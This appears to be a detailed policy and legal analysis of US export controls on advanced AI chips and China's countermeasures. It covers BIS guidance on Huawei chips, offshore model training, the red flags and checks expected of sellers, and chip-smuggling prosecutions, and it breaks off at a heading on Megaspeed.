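China adopted the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in June 2021. Article 12, which matters most to ordinary companies, forbids any organisation or individual from implementing, or helping to implement, a foreign country's discriminatory restrictive measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. A Chinese party whose rights are harmed by a violation can sue in a Chinese court to stop it and to seek compensation.

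Until 2025, Chinese officials had used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law mainly against foreign interference over Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet, according to *From Legislation to Action* by the lawyers Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025). In March 2025, two months before the Huawei chip guidance, the government issued regulations that gave acts harming China's sovereignty, security or development interests equal weight with interference in its internal affairs. Chip export controls fit the first description much more easily than the second.

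If a company breaches Article 12, the regulations also let officials act without waiting for a lawsuit. They can summon the company for an interview, order it to correct its conduct and take "corresponding disposal measures". The regulations do not define that phrase or set a scale of fines for it. Yin and colleagues point out that these powers cover foreign companies as well as Chinese ones.

The government can impose heavier penalties by placing people and organisations on a countermeasures list. It can list anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in drafting, adopting or implementing a discriminatory measure, and it can extend the penalties to their spouses and other relatives, according to China Justice Observer's *Anti-foreign Sanctions Law of China(2021)* (2021). In principle, the list could therefore include both the officials who wrote the guidance and a company that acted on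 it. The government can:

- refuse visas and deport people;
- freeze property in China, including bank deposits, shares and intellectual property;
- forbid people and companies in China to do business with the listed party;
- restrict its trade, investment and access to data, or fine it.

Everyone in China must carry out these penalties. A bank in Shanghai that kept serving a listed company could lose access to government contracts or be unable to send data abroad, and officials could stop its managers from leaving the country. The 2025 regulations gave listed parties a right to apply for removal, which the original law lacked, but applicants must show what they have done to correct their behaviour.

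### Whether China has used the law over the guidance

No lawsuit, correction order or listing under the law over the Huawei chip guidance appears to have become public. Cases under Article 12 are rare. Geopolitechs found only one, which China's Supreme People's Court described in its 2024 work report. A Chinese company had built a floating oil storage and water treatment module for a European client. The US Treasury then sanctioned the builder, and the client withheld almost 100 million yuan (about $14 million), citing the sanctions. The builder sued in China, and the client eventually obtained a US licence and paid.

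The client could satisfy both governments because the US Treasury was willing to license the payment. A user of Ascend chips would need similar permission from BIS, which is less likely to grant it.

China has since used legal orders to stop companies from complying with foreign measures. On 2 May 2026 the Commerce Ministry forbade Chinese people and companies to comply with US sanctions on five refineries linked to trade with Iran, according to a note by the law firm Debevoise, *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). The order cites the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law but rests mainly on blocking rules from 2021, which the ministry had never used. It also binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, whatever their head offices' policies. Two weeks later the Justice Ministry used regulations only a month old to forbid anyone to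 assist a European Union investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment.

Beijing has issued no such order about Ascend chips. A spokesperson's warning leaves companies unsure of their legal position but commits the government to little. An order would force it to punish companies that disobeyed, including foreign investors it wants to keep. Debevoise notes that China has used its retaliation powers sparingly. But a Chinese company can sue under Article 12 without an order, so the risk of a lawsuit remains even if the government holds back.

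### A German company with a subsidiary in Shanghai

Suppose a German machine maker sells to US customers and designs its products with American software. Its Shanghai subsidiary rents an office from a landlord who runs the building's security cameras on Ascend 910B servers. The subsidiary also rents time on a Chinese cloud supplier's Ascend servers to check photographs of machine parts for defects. Managers at the Munich head office have read both the BIS guidance and the Chinese ministry's warning.

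The lease is the easier problem. The subsidiary does not own the landlord's servers or run anything on them, and General Prohibition 10 does not cover renting an office. BIS would have to read the word "use" very broadly to include a tenant whom the cameras film. Moving out because of the guidance would reduce a very small US risk but give the landlord grounds for a lawsuit in China.

The cloud contract is harder, because the subsidiary's own work runs on the chips. BIS officials read the prohibition broadly and would probably regard this as use. The company has four main choices:

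| Choice | Risk from the United States | Risk from China |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the contract | BIS could penalise the subsidiary or cut the group off from US products | None under Article 12 |
| Cancel it and cite the guidance | Only for past use | The supplier can sue, and officials can order the company to correct its conduct |
| Let it expire and choose another supplier on price | For use until the contract ends | Low, unless evidence shows that the guidance was the real reason |
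| Ask BIS for permission to continue | None for the approved use, if BIS agrees | Unclear, because the company must report its supplier to the US government |

Letting the contract expire is the safest choice because the two laws conflict less than they first seem to. Article 12 forbids companies to reject Ascend chips *because of* a discriminatory foreign measure, but it doesn't require anyone to buy them. A subsidiary that has always rented Nvidia chips because its software runs better on them can keep renting them without breaking either law. The "direct legal conflict" that Geopolitechs describes mainly affects companies that already use Ascend chips and would have kept using them if not for the warning.

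A dispute would therefore depend on the company's motive. Geopolitechs asks how a court would tell whether a company acted because its project was delayed or because it feared US penalties. Written instructions from Munich banning Ascend chips throughout the group would be strong evidence for the supplier. Neither the law nor the regulations define "assisting in implementation", and Geopolitechs also asks whether a contract clause requiring suppliers to follow the guidance would count.

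Making the supplier check that BIS advises may increase a company's risk in China even before it decides anything about the chips, because the supplier could present a question about US authorisation there as the first step in carrying out the guidance. China's April 2026 supply chain security regulations also prohibit certain supply chain investigations, and Debevoise advises companies to avoid requests to business partners that could seem too broad.

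The subsidiary cannot simply ask the Chinese government for an exemption. The 2021 blocking rules let companies apply for an exemption from a prohibition order, but the ministry has not issued such an order on Ascend chips. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has no waiver system, unlike the European Union's equivalent, according to Geopolitechs.

If the subsidiary kept the contract and BIS brought a case, the company could argue that Chinese law had left it no choice. US courts call this defence foreign sovereign compulsion, and they also weigh the interests of foreign governments under the related principle of comity. When US buyers accused Chinese vitamin C manufacturers of fixing prices, the manufacturers argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. A federal appeals court ruled for them. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2018 because the appeals court had treated the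 Chinese government's account of its own law as conclusive, but the appeals court ruled for them again in 2021.

The machine maker would have a weaker argument. It could not point to a Chinese order requiring it to use the servers, and a court might find that it could have changed suppliers for commercial reasons. Geopolitechs also expects the US government to invoke national security, on which judges usually defer to it. The defence would not help if BIS simply put the company on the Entity List.

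### The Malaysian announcement

The clearest public test of the guidance outside China came in Malaysia, six days after BIS published it. On 19 May 2025, Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, launched the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure project. She said Malaysia would be the first country to activate Ascend servers "at national scale" and would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025).

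The system she described as already running had only eight Ascend processors and was operated by a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. A single AI server commonly holds that many. The system hosted an openly available model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Sacks used the speech to argue that the diffusion rule's withdrawal had come "just in time". Teo's office then retracted her remarks without explanation, within about a day of the speech. On 21 May the trade ministry said that the project was not a government one and that Malaysia remained fully committed to all applicable export control laws (Free Malaysia Today, *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry*, 2025). Huawei denied selling any Ascend chips in Malaysia and said the government had bought none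 (Malay Mail, 2025). That denial is hard to reconcile with the eight processors Teo mentioned, unless Skyvast got them from someone else or Huawei supplied them without a sale.

The trade ministry's mention of export control laws suggests that officials had the guidance in mind and did not want Washington to see Malaysia as a Huawei customer. The episode is weaker evidence that the guidance stopped anyone from using the chips. Malaysia withdrew a statement, but nobody showed that an order existed or announced that one had been cancelled. Sacks had also turned a local launch into an argument about US policy, which would have embarrassed the government even without a legal risk. Teo had made her announcement after BIS issued the guidance, so it had not discouraged her at first.

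The episode is also weak evidence of how companies weigh the two countries' laws, because Teo's office backed down on 20 May, a day before Beijing threatened to use the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

### Later disputes over chips

In September 2025 China's Commerce Ministry opened an investigation into whether US measures discriminated against China's chip industry. The ministry linked the investigation to US export controls and what it called the suppression of advanced computing chips and AI, but did not name the Huawei chip guidance. It also opened an anti-dumping case against certain US analog chips, which process signals such as sound and temperature. When it announced that case, it accused the United States of trying to "maliciously block and suppress" China's chip products and AI industry. Analog chips have little to do with AI computing, so the ministry was probably looking for US products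 it could put pressure on.

By 2026 the dispute had shifted from Chinese chips to Chinese companies' access to American chips. After BIS confirmed on 31 May that Chinese-owned buyers abroad still needed licences, He Yongqian accused the United States of abusing export controls and harming Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). She asked Washington to end its discriminatory measures but did not threaten a response.

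The ministry reacted more strongly to the November 2026 rule, which requires licences for advanced chips bound for companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. On 17 November, the day after the Commerce Department announced the rule, the ministry said that the United States was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It said China "will take countermeasures" if Washington persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law uses "countermeasures" to mean penalties such as asset freezes and trade bans, although the ministry did not cite the law this time. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*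 (2026).

Beijing also had a practical reason to object. Tighter US control over data centres in South-East Asia threatened places where Chinese companies could use the H200s they had to keep outside the mainland.

Neither ministry specified the countermeasures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and both spoke warmly of stable relations. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts quoted the next day in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new chip restrictions among the main threats to the truce.

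## The warning against training Chinese AI models on US chips

Chinese AI developers can train their models on American chips by renting servers in other countries. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* of 13 May 2025 sets out when such training may require a licence.

Renting was possible because US controls restrict who may receive a chip, and a customer who rents one receives only the results of its calculations. In an advisory opinion of January 2009, BIS told a company that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter if a foreign customer sent its results abroad.

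BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. Someone abroad who uses a program on a US server without downloading it sends data in and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. The lawyer DeButts (2014) thought that, with this opinion, BIS had fully explained how cloud companies could serve foreign customers without an export licence. A Chinese developer could therefore rent H100s in Malaysia even though BIS would have refused a licence to ship them to Hangzhou.

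The 2009 opinion included an exception for weapons. US persons may not knowingly perform a service that will directly assist work on missiles in a D:4 country, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS held that this ban covered cloud services too. In 2025 BIS called the model-training statement an "update to previous advisory opinions", but the statement built on the exception and left the general principle in place.

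### The three situations

BIS based the statement on the *catch-all controls* in part 744 of the EAR. Most licence requirements start from the control list, whereas these depend on what an item is for or who will use it. They can therefore apply to an ordinary laptop bound for a friendly country. According to BIS, they may also apply to advanced AI chips, and to servers containing them, in three situations:

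- A company, American or foreign, supplies chips to a cloud provider or anyone else, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
- The use or user of chips already in a data centre changes, and the new user will train such models.
- A US person provides support, or performs any contract, service or employment, knowing that it may assist such training.

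The rule for chips already in a data centre is the hardest to reconcile with the 2009 opinion. Since a new end use or end user counts as an in-country transfer, a data centre that bought chips to serve local banks might need a licence to let a Chinese developer use them, even though the chips stay in the building. But BIS refers to training by a "transferee", and under the 2009 opinion a customer who rents computing power receives no goods. The argument for a transfer is more convincing if a tenant controls a whole cluster for three years than if it rents by the hour. Morrison Foerster describes as "contestable" the further claims BIS made about the legal status of such arrangements in the November 2026 rule.

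US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. An American engineer at a Malaysian cloud company could personally need a licence, even for work on chips that are not subject to the EAR. The required link between the service and the weapons work was also looser than in 2009, when the service had to "directly assist" that work.

### The condition that is easy to miss

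A company needs a licence only if it knows both that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence and that the training is for a company in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS states the first condition in the sentence that introduces the three situations. It is easy to miss because BIS then uses the word "knowledge" again in each situation to refer to the second condition.

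The EAR also defines military intelligence narrowly, as roughly the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed forces, not the armed forces as a whole.

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* presents this as a two-step test. A company first asks whether it is helping to train a model for a customer located or headquartered in a D:5 country. If so, that is a red flag, which the company must consider when it asks whether it knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use. The firm thought ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to bring a case.

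Lawyers may reasonably differ about how much the red flag proves. WilmerHale thought the May 2025 guidance documents "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters. That is largely right for the Huawei chip guidance, in which BIS asserted a "high probability" that somebody had needed a licence. In the model-training statement, BIS determined only that access to the chips "has the potential to enable" the forbidden uses. Almost any capable language model has that potential, since an intelligence officer could use it to summarise intercepted messages. A data centre operator who has read the statement knows of a possibility, which falls short of the high probability in the EAR's definition of knowledge.

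At the end of the document, BIS made the condition less clear by listing the training of models for Chinese companies among the activities that may need a licence, without mentioning weapons or intelligence. A cautious company could read this as a warning against all such work.

### Inference and the Entity List

According to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded*, Commerce's press release described the statement as a warning about the "training and inference" of Chinese models. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. The statement itself covers only training, which BIS defines in a footnote as feeding a model large quantities of data while optimisation algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance.

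A Chinese chatbot that serves customers from a Malaysian data centre is outside that definition, and a model that only writes practice material for training another model probably is too. But the catch-all controls predate the statement and do not depend on it, so a company that knowingly used US chips to run a model for a Chinese military intelligence unit could still violate them.

BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List if they train models for Chinese companies and those models *could* support weapons or military-intelligence uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". This threat reaches much further than the licence requirement, because BIS would not have to show that the company knew of any such use, or even that one existed. Reed Smith pointed out the risk for non-US companies.

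A listing could cut a data centre off from new chips and spare parts. But carrying out the threat would also hurt BIS, because the agency would be punishing a customer of American chipmakers for something its own rules allowed. No listing of a data centre for this reason appears to have become public.

### A Singapore tenant in a Malaysian data centre

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre with 4,000 H200s. In early 2026 it leases half of them to a Singapore company whose parent develops language models in Hangzhou. None of the companies is on the Entity List.

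The headquarters rule does not apply because the Malaysian company bought the chips. It would apply if the tenant had bought the servers and rented only space and electricity.

The purpose of the lease also matters. Singapore staff who train the parent's next model are working on behalf of a company headquartered in China. If they train a model for their own customers in Singapore, the tenant can argue that the BIS statement does not apply, because it refers only to parties "headquartered" in China. The Huawei chip guidance also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in China. The tenant's argument would be weak if the parent kept the finished model.

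Even if the model is for the parent, the need for a licence depends on what the data centre knows about its use:

| What the data centre learns | Result under the statement |
|---|---|
| The tenant is training its Chinese parent's next model | A red flag, but no licence requirement |
| The model will power a shopping assistant | The same |
| The parent sells office software to Chinese ministries | A reason to ask more questions, but probably not knowledge |
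| The parent has agreed to supply the model to a Chinese military intelligence unit | Licence requirement |
| The press reports such an agreement, and the managers decide not to ask about it | BIS could infer knowledge |

If the server maker knew of the agreement before it shipped the chips, it needed a licence to ship them. If the agreement became known after delivery, the data centre would need a licence to let the training continue, assuming BIS is right that the change of use is a transfer.

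Data centres have difficulty discovering such facts. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 explained that a cloud provider cannot see which application its customer runs. The Malaysian company would have to rely on the tenant's assurances, public records and the customer checks that BIS recommended the same day. Since 19 November 2026, a separate rule has required licences for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even for civilian models.

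### Documented rentals in 2025 and 2026

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were among the Chinese companies training their latest models in South-East Asia in November 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times story. They typically leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. DeepSeek instead trained in China, where it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export bans. Companies could not move private data out of China, so they had to customise models for many Chinese clients at home.

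The Wall Street Journal traced one rental, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Aivres, a US-based server maker, sold 32 racks of Nvidia chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat bought them only after it had a customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health.

Aivres was also to supply a much larger project for ByteDance in Malaysia. Tanna and Christy of Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, put its likely cost at more than $2.5 billion. The owner, Aolani Cloud, had only about $100 million of hardware at the time. It was unclear who was paying for the expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. This matters because the arrangement complies with the headquarters rule only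 if Aolani is really the buyer.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that the British company Nscale had about $3 billion in compute leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

| Developer | Provider and place | Chips | Status when reported |
|---|---|---:|---|
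| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell | Installed by October 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | about 36,000 B200 | Planned, March 2026 |
| ByteDance | A data centre in Indonesia | over 7,000 B200 | Under consideration, March 2026 |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300 | Agreed, December 2026 |

These figures come mostly from unnamed sources, and some of the chips may never have entered service. But the quantities are large by the diffusion rule's standards. At a TPP of about 36,000 per chip, ByteDance's Malaysian cluster would have a total TPP of 1.3 billion, well above the rule's ordinary three-year limit of 790 million for all of Malaysia.

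INF Tech's chips total about 83 million TPP, three times the rule's yearly limit for small orders. Aivres therefore formally needed a licence to send them to Indonesia in 2025, unless another exception applied. Lawyers described the deal as completely legal, but that was true only if exporters could rely on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule.

INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen, so the limits on US persons apply to him wherever he works. They would restrict him only if he knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use, and the company says it does no research with military applications.

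### Whether the statement changed behaviour

Public evidence suggests the warning had little effect on large rentals. The Financial Times' sources described a steady increase in offshore training after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. BIS published its warning a month later, and the increase continued. Nvidia was openly comfortable with the practice, and its spokesperson said of the ByteDance project that the export rules allowed such clouds "by design".

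BIS still considered the matter open in August 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agency was then studying how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. When BIS announced its binding rule in November, Representative Moolenaar said that China had been exploiting loopholes in the controls "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

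Chinese companies reacted more visibly to the prospect of that kind of rule. A few days before the announcement, they were trying to rent capacity abroad because they feared tighter restrictions, according to three people cited in a Reuters story that AsiaOne carried as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The May 2025 statement does not appear to have led to a similar rush or to a retreat.

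The statement may still have had effects that outsiders cannot see. Some data centres may have turned customers away, and others may have asked for written assurances that a model had no military use. INF Tech denied doing military research, which is the kind of assurance a careful data centre operator would want, though the company had other reasons to give it. If the statement did change contracts in this way, it discouraged a few dangerous uses and left commercial training alone, much as its text suggests.

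### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would deal with renting more directly by amending the 2018 export control statute to cover remote access as well as the movement of goods. Commerce could then require a licence before a foreign company used controlled items through a cloud network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The bill's definition of remote access includes access on a "reckless, or negligent basis". This is broader than the EAR's "knowledge" standard, which does not cover mere carelessness.

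A House committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0 on 9 April 2025, two days after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act*. The full House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a version from Senator David McCormick. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still showed the House bill there in August.

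In June 2026 Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), by the news agency IANS.

The November 2026 rule made the Remote Access Security Act less urgent but not redundant. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS narrowed its 2009 position without entirely overturning it. BIS still regulates the supply and transfer of chips to data centres, and the Act would let it regulate the rental of those chips too. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) says that the Chinese companies seeking to rent chips that month feared a scandal around Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief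 executive, would help the bill through Congress.

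## The signs of diversion and the checks expected of sellers

The remaining document that BIS issued on 13 May 2025, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), concerns chips that physically reach China through a false buyer or a third country. It lists eleven warning signs, or red flags, and seven checks for sellers. A month earlier, Singapore had told companies not to use the city-state to evade other countries' chip controls, according to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025).

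### The eleven red flags

Two of the flags concern the customer's past purchases. One applies if the customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began, and the other applies if it received some but its purchases rose sharply afterwards. The date matters because a smuggler had little reason to set up business before there was a control to evade. But demand for AI chips rose everywhere after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Neither flag means much by itself, because most honest buyers raise one of them too.

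Five flags concern addresses and appearances:

- a home address, for an order too large for personal use;
- almost no presence online, or an English website that does not match the version in another language;
- a final recipient with no obvious use for AI chips, such as a bank or a freight forwarder;
- an address close to that of a party on a US government blacklist;
- an end user whose address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.

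Another flag applies if the seller does not know where the chips will end up, or cannot find out whether the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. This flag matters more than most because the location of the headquarters or parent determines whether the headquarters rule requires a licence. A related flag covers buyers with addresses in countries to which exports already require a licence, such as the United Arab Emirates. It does not belong on the list, since an address in Dubai is a reason to apply for a licence rather than a sign of deceit.

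The last two flags concern data centres. One applies if the data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the order. The other applies if a cloud provider cannot confirm that none of its users is headquartered in China. A provider that openly rents to ByteDance also raises that flag, although such rentals were usually legal.

### The seven checks

BIS recommends the checks for new customers and for cloud providers, especially outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of US allies. The seller should:

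1. look up when the customer was founded, and take more care if it was after October 2022;
2. trace its owners, to see whether any parent is in a D:5 country or Macau;
3. compare the order with the customer's line of business;
4. tell the customer which countries need a licence, before doing any business;
5. obtain an end-user certificate;
6. obtain a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers;
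7. assess whether the data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of such servers.

In the certificate, the customer names every party to the deal, states what the chips are for and promises not to pass them on for weapons or military-intelligence uses. BIS suggests that sellers also ask for the installation address, the name of the next buyer if the customer plans to resell, and a new customer's business licence. A refusal to sign may be a red flag. Customers can still lie in a certificate, but prosecutors then have a false document, and false documents appear in nearly every case described below.

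For the data centre's statement, BIS regards a site visit as best practice, and accepts an independent certified auditor instead.

### How many chips 10 megawatts can run

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, but the processors, network cards and fans around it also draw power. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

10,000 kW ÷ 10.2 kW per server ≈ 980 servers

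980 servers × 8 chips ≈ 7,800 H100s

If the 10 megawatts must also cover the building's cooling and power losses, and these add 30 per cent, the figure falls to about 6,000. BIS did not specify whether the 10 megawatts includes them, though its wording refers to the servers.

At 15,824 TPP per chip, 7,800 H100s total about 124 million TPP, more than four times the diffusion rule's yearly limit for small orders. Because BIS set the threshold in megawatts, it allows more processing power as chips become more efficient. A server with eight B200s draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts supports about 5,600 B200s, which together have roughly 60 per cent more processing power than the 7,800 H100s.

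BIS chose the threshold with the training of Chinese models in mind, and it is less useful against smuggling. The roughly 7,000 chips in one of the largest prosecutions would have needed about 9 megawatts, so a buyer could have named one data centre below the threshold as the destination for the whole order.

### The legal effect of skipping a check

Under BIS's older "know your customer" guidance, which is part of the EAR, a seller who sees no red flags may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to investigate. BIS now expects chip sellers to make several of the seven checks even if no red flag has appeared.

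Skipping these checks is not an offence. But according to A&O Shearman, BIS could treat the omission as wilful avoidance of the facts, and therefore as "reason to know" that a violation would occur. The omission could also increase the penalty. BIS warns in the guidance that sellers may not "self-blind".

Suppose a seller ships servers to Malaysia without asking who owns the buyer. If the servers stay there with a genuine Malaysian company, nobody has broken the law. If the buyer sends them on to Shenzhen, the seller's liability may depend on what it knew, because its own shipment may not have needed a licence. Its failure to ask then becomes evidence against it. A seller that asked, received a plausible answer and recorded it is much safer, even if the buyer lied.

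### An order from Johor

Suppose that in June 2025 a cloud company in Johor, Malaysia, orders 250 servers with eight H100s each from a Californian server maker.

| What the server maker finds | Red flag? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The company dates from March 2024 and has never bought such chips | Yes, but a weak one | Ask who its customers will be |
| Its English website offers cloud services, its Chinese one freight forwarding | Yes | Ask for its business licence and past contracts |
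| One man owns all the shares, and he will not say who is funding the purchase | Yes, if this leaves the real parent unclear | Trace the ownership |
| The data centre has reserved 1 megawatt for the company | Yes | Ask where the remaining servers will go |
| The company certifies that it has no Chinese users | No | Keep the certificate |

The power supply is the most telling sign. At 10.2 kilowatts each, 250 servers need 2.55 megawatts, but a 1-megawatt hall can run only 98 of them. If the buyer shows a lease for a second hall, the server maker can call the landlord, visit the hall and ship the other 152 servers once the power is connected. If the buyer refuses a visit, the server maker should hold the order.

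BIS does not say how many red flags are too many or how much explanation is enough. The question would be simpler if the owner were acting for a parent company in Shenzhen, because BIS interprets the headquarters rule to cover such a sale.

### The list against real cases

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The table covers five prosecutions and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company still under investigation. Most of the amounts are alleged.

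| Case | Chips or value | Route | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro insiders | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted in a few weeks | US, Taiwan, South-East Asia, China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| EarthMade Computer | Over $300 million of servers | US, Malaysia and Singapore, China | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Hao Global | About 7,000 H100s and H200s, worth $160 million, not all of which left the US | US, then Singapore or Canada, Hong Kong and China | Company and owner pleaded guilty; two others pleaded not guilty |
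| Thai front companies | 750 servers, worth $170 million, ordered but not obtained | US, Thailand, China (planned) | Three people charged |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; shipments of H100s and H200s stopped | US, Malaysia and Thailand, China | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Megaspeed | About $2 billion of Nvidia processors bought; amount diverted, if any, unknown | Singapore company with data centres mainly in Malaysia | No charges reported |

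Most of the purchases came before May 2025, so the sellers did not yet have BIS's list. But the server maker Supermicro had the list by the time of the inspections, the most important part of its case.

Prosecutors accuse Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, of working with a manager in Taiwan and a broker, Willy Sun, to sell servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, $510 million of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. The timing would fit a rush to beat the diffusion rule's 15 May deadline, though the department does not give this as the reason. The South-East Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors have not said how much in total reached China.

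The visible warning was the size of the orders compared with the buyer's data centres. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance staff noticed this, held shipments and began audits, but that Liaw and the Taiwan manager allegedly had the holds lifted. The manager also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data centre space. If the indictment is right, a comment in Fortune (2026) that the compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme is a little unfair to the staff.

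In August 2025 an audit recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the inspectors saw non-working replicas while the real machines were already in China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the replicas. The alleged scheme therefore faked both things BIS recommends, paperwork from a data centre and an on-site visit. Inspectors who had asked to see the servers running would have been much harder to fool.

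Supermicro (2026), which is not a defendant, calls itself a victim of the scheme. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027.

In the Hao Global case, the first buyer was in Texas. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes how Alan Hsu's company obtained chips and falsified the shipping papers. The Wire China traced the orders to Lenovo, which sells Nvidia servers and parts. Hsu told Lenovo the first batch, 60 circuit boards holding up to eight H100s each, was for a US user, but it went from North Carolina to New York, Singapore and Hong Kong. He said the next order, for 2,400 chips, was for an AI company in Thailand. A Hong Kong logistics company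 had wired him the deposit two days before he paid it to Lenovo.

Although that transfer was hidden from Lenovo, the company could see that a little-known buyer was ordering tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips for somebody else, and it could have called the supposed user or asked to visit its data centre. Lenovo says it made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. BIS agents stopped the first shipment of the second order in Atlanta. The network then used warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's name with the invented brand "SANDKYAN" and sent the goods to Canada as "adapters". When agents quietly removed chips from another warehouse, the smugglers thought thieves had taken them and paid an undercover agent a $1 million ransom.

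The signs of diversion that a seller can see depend on its place in the supply chain, as the case of EarthMade, a Californian reseller, shows. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024. A shipping company has no use for AI servers, so these sales closely match one of BIS's red flags. But EarthMade's owner, Greg Lui, is himself accused of smuggling (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026), and whoever supplied him saw only an American computer dealer.

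The Florida case shows the same weakness. Janford Realtor never took part in a property deal, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), and an estate agent ordering AI chips would quickly fail the line-of-business check. But its alleged supplier, the owner of an Alabama electronics company, is one of the defendants, so he had no reason to make the check.

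Sellers spotted the Thai scheme, in which three people allegedly used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers, 600 of them with restricted chips. According to The Daily Signal, Nvidia and Supermicro reported them to the authorities, and the purchases appeared to have fallen through by February 2024, more than a year before BIS published its list.

### Megaspeed

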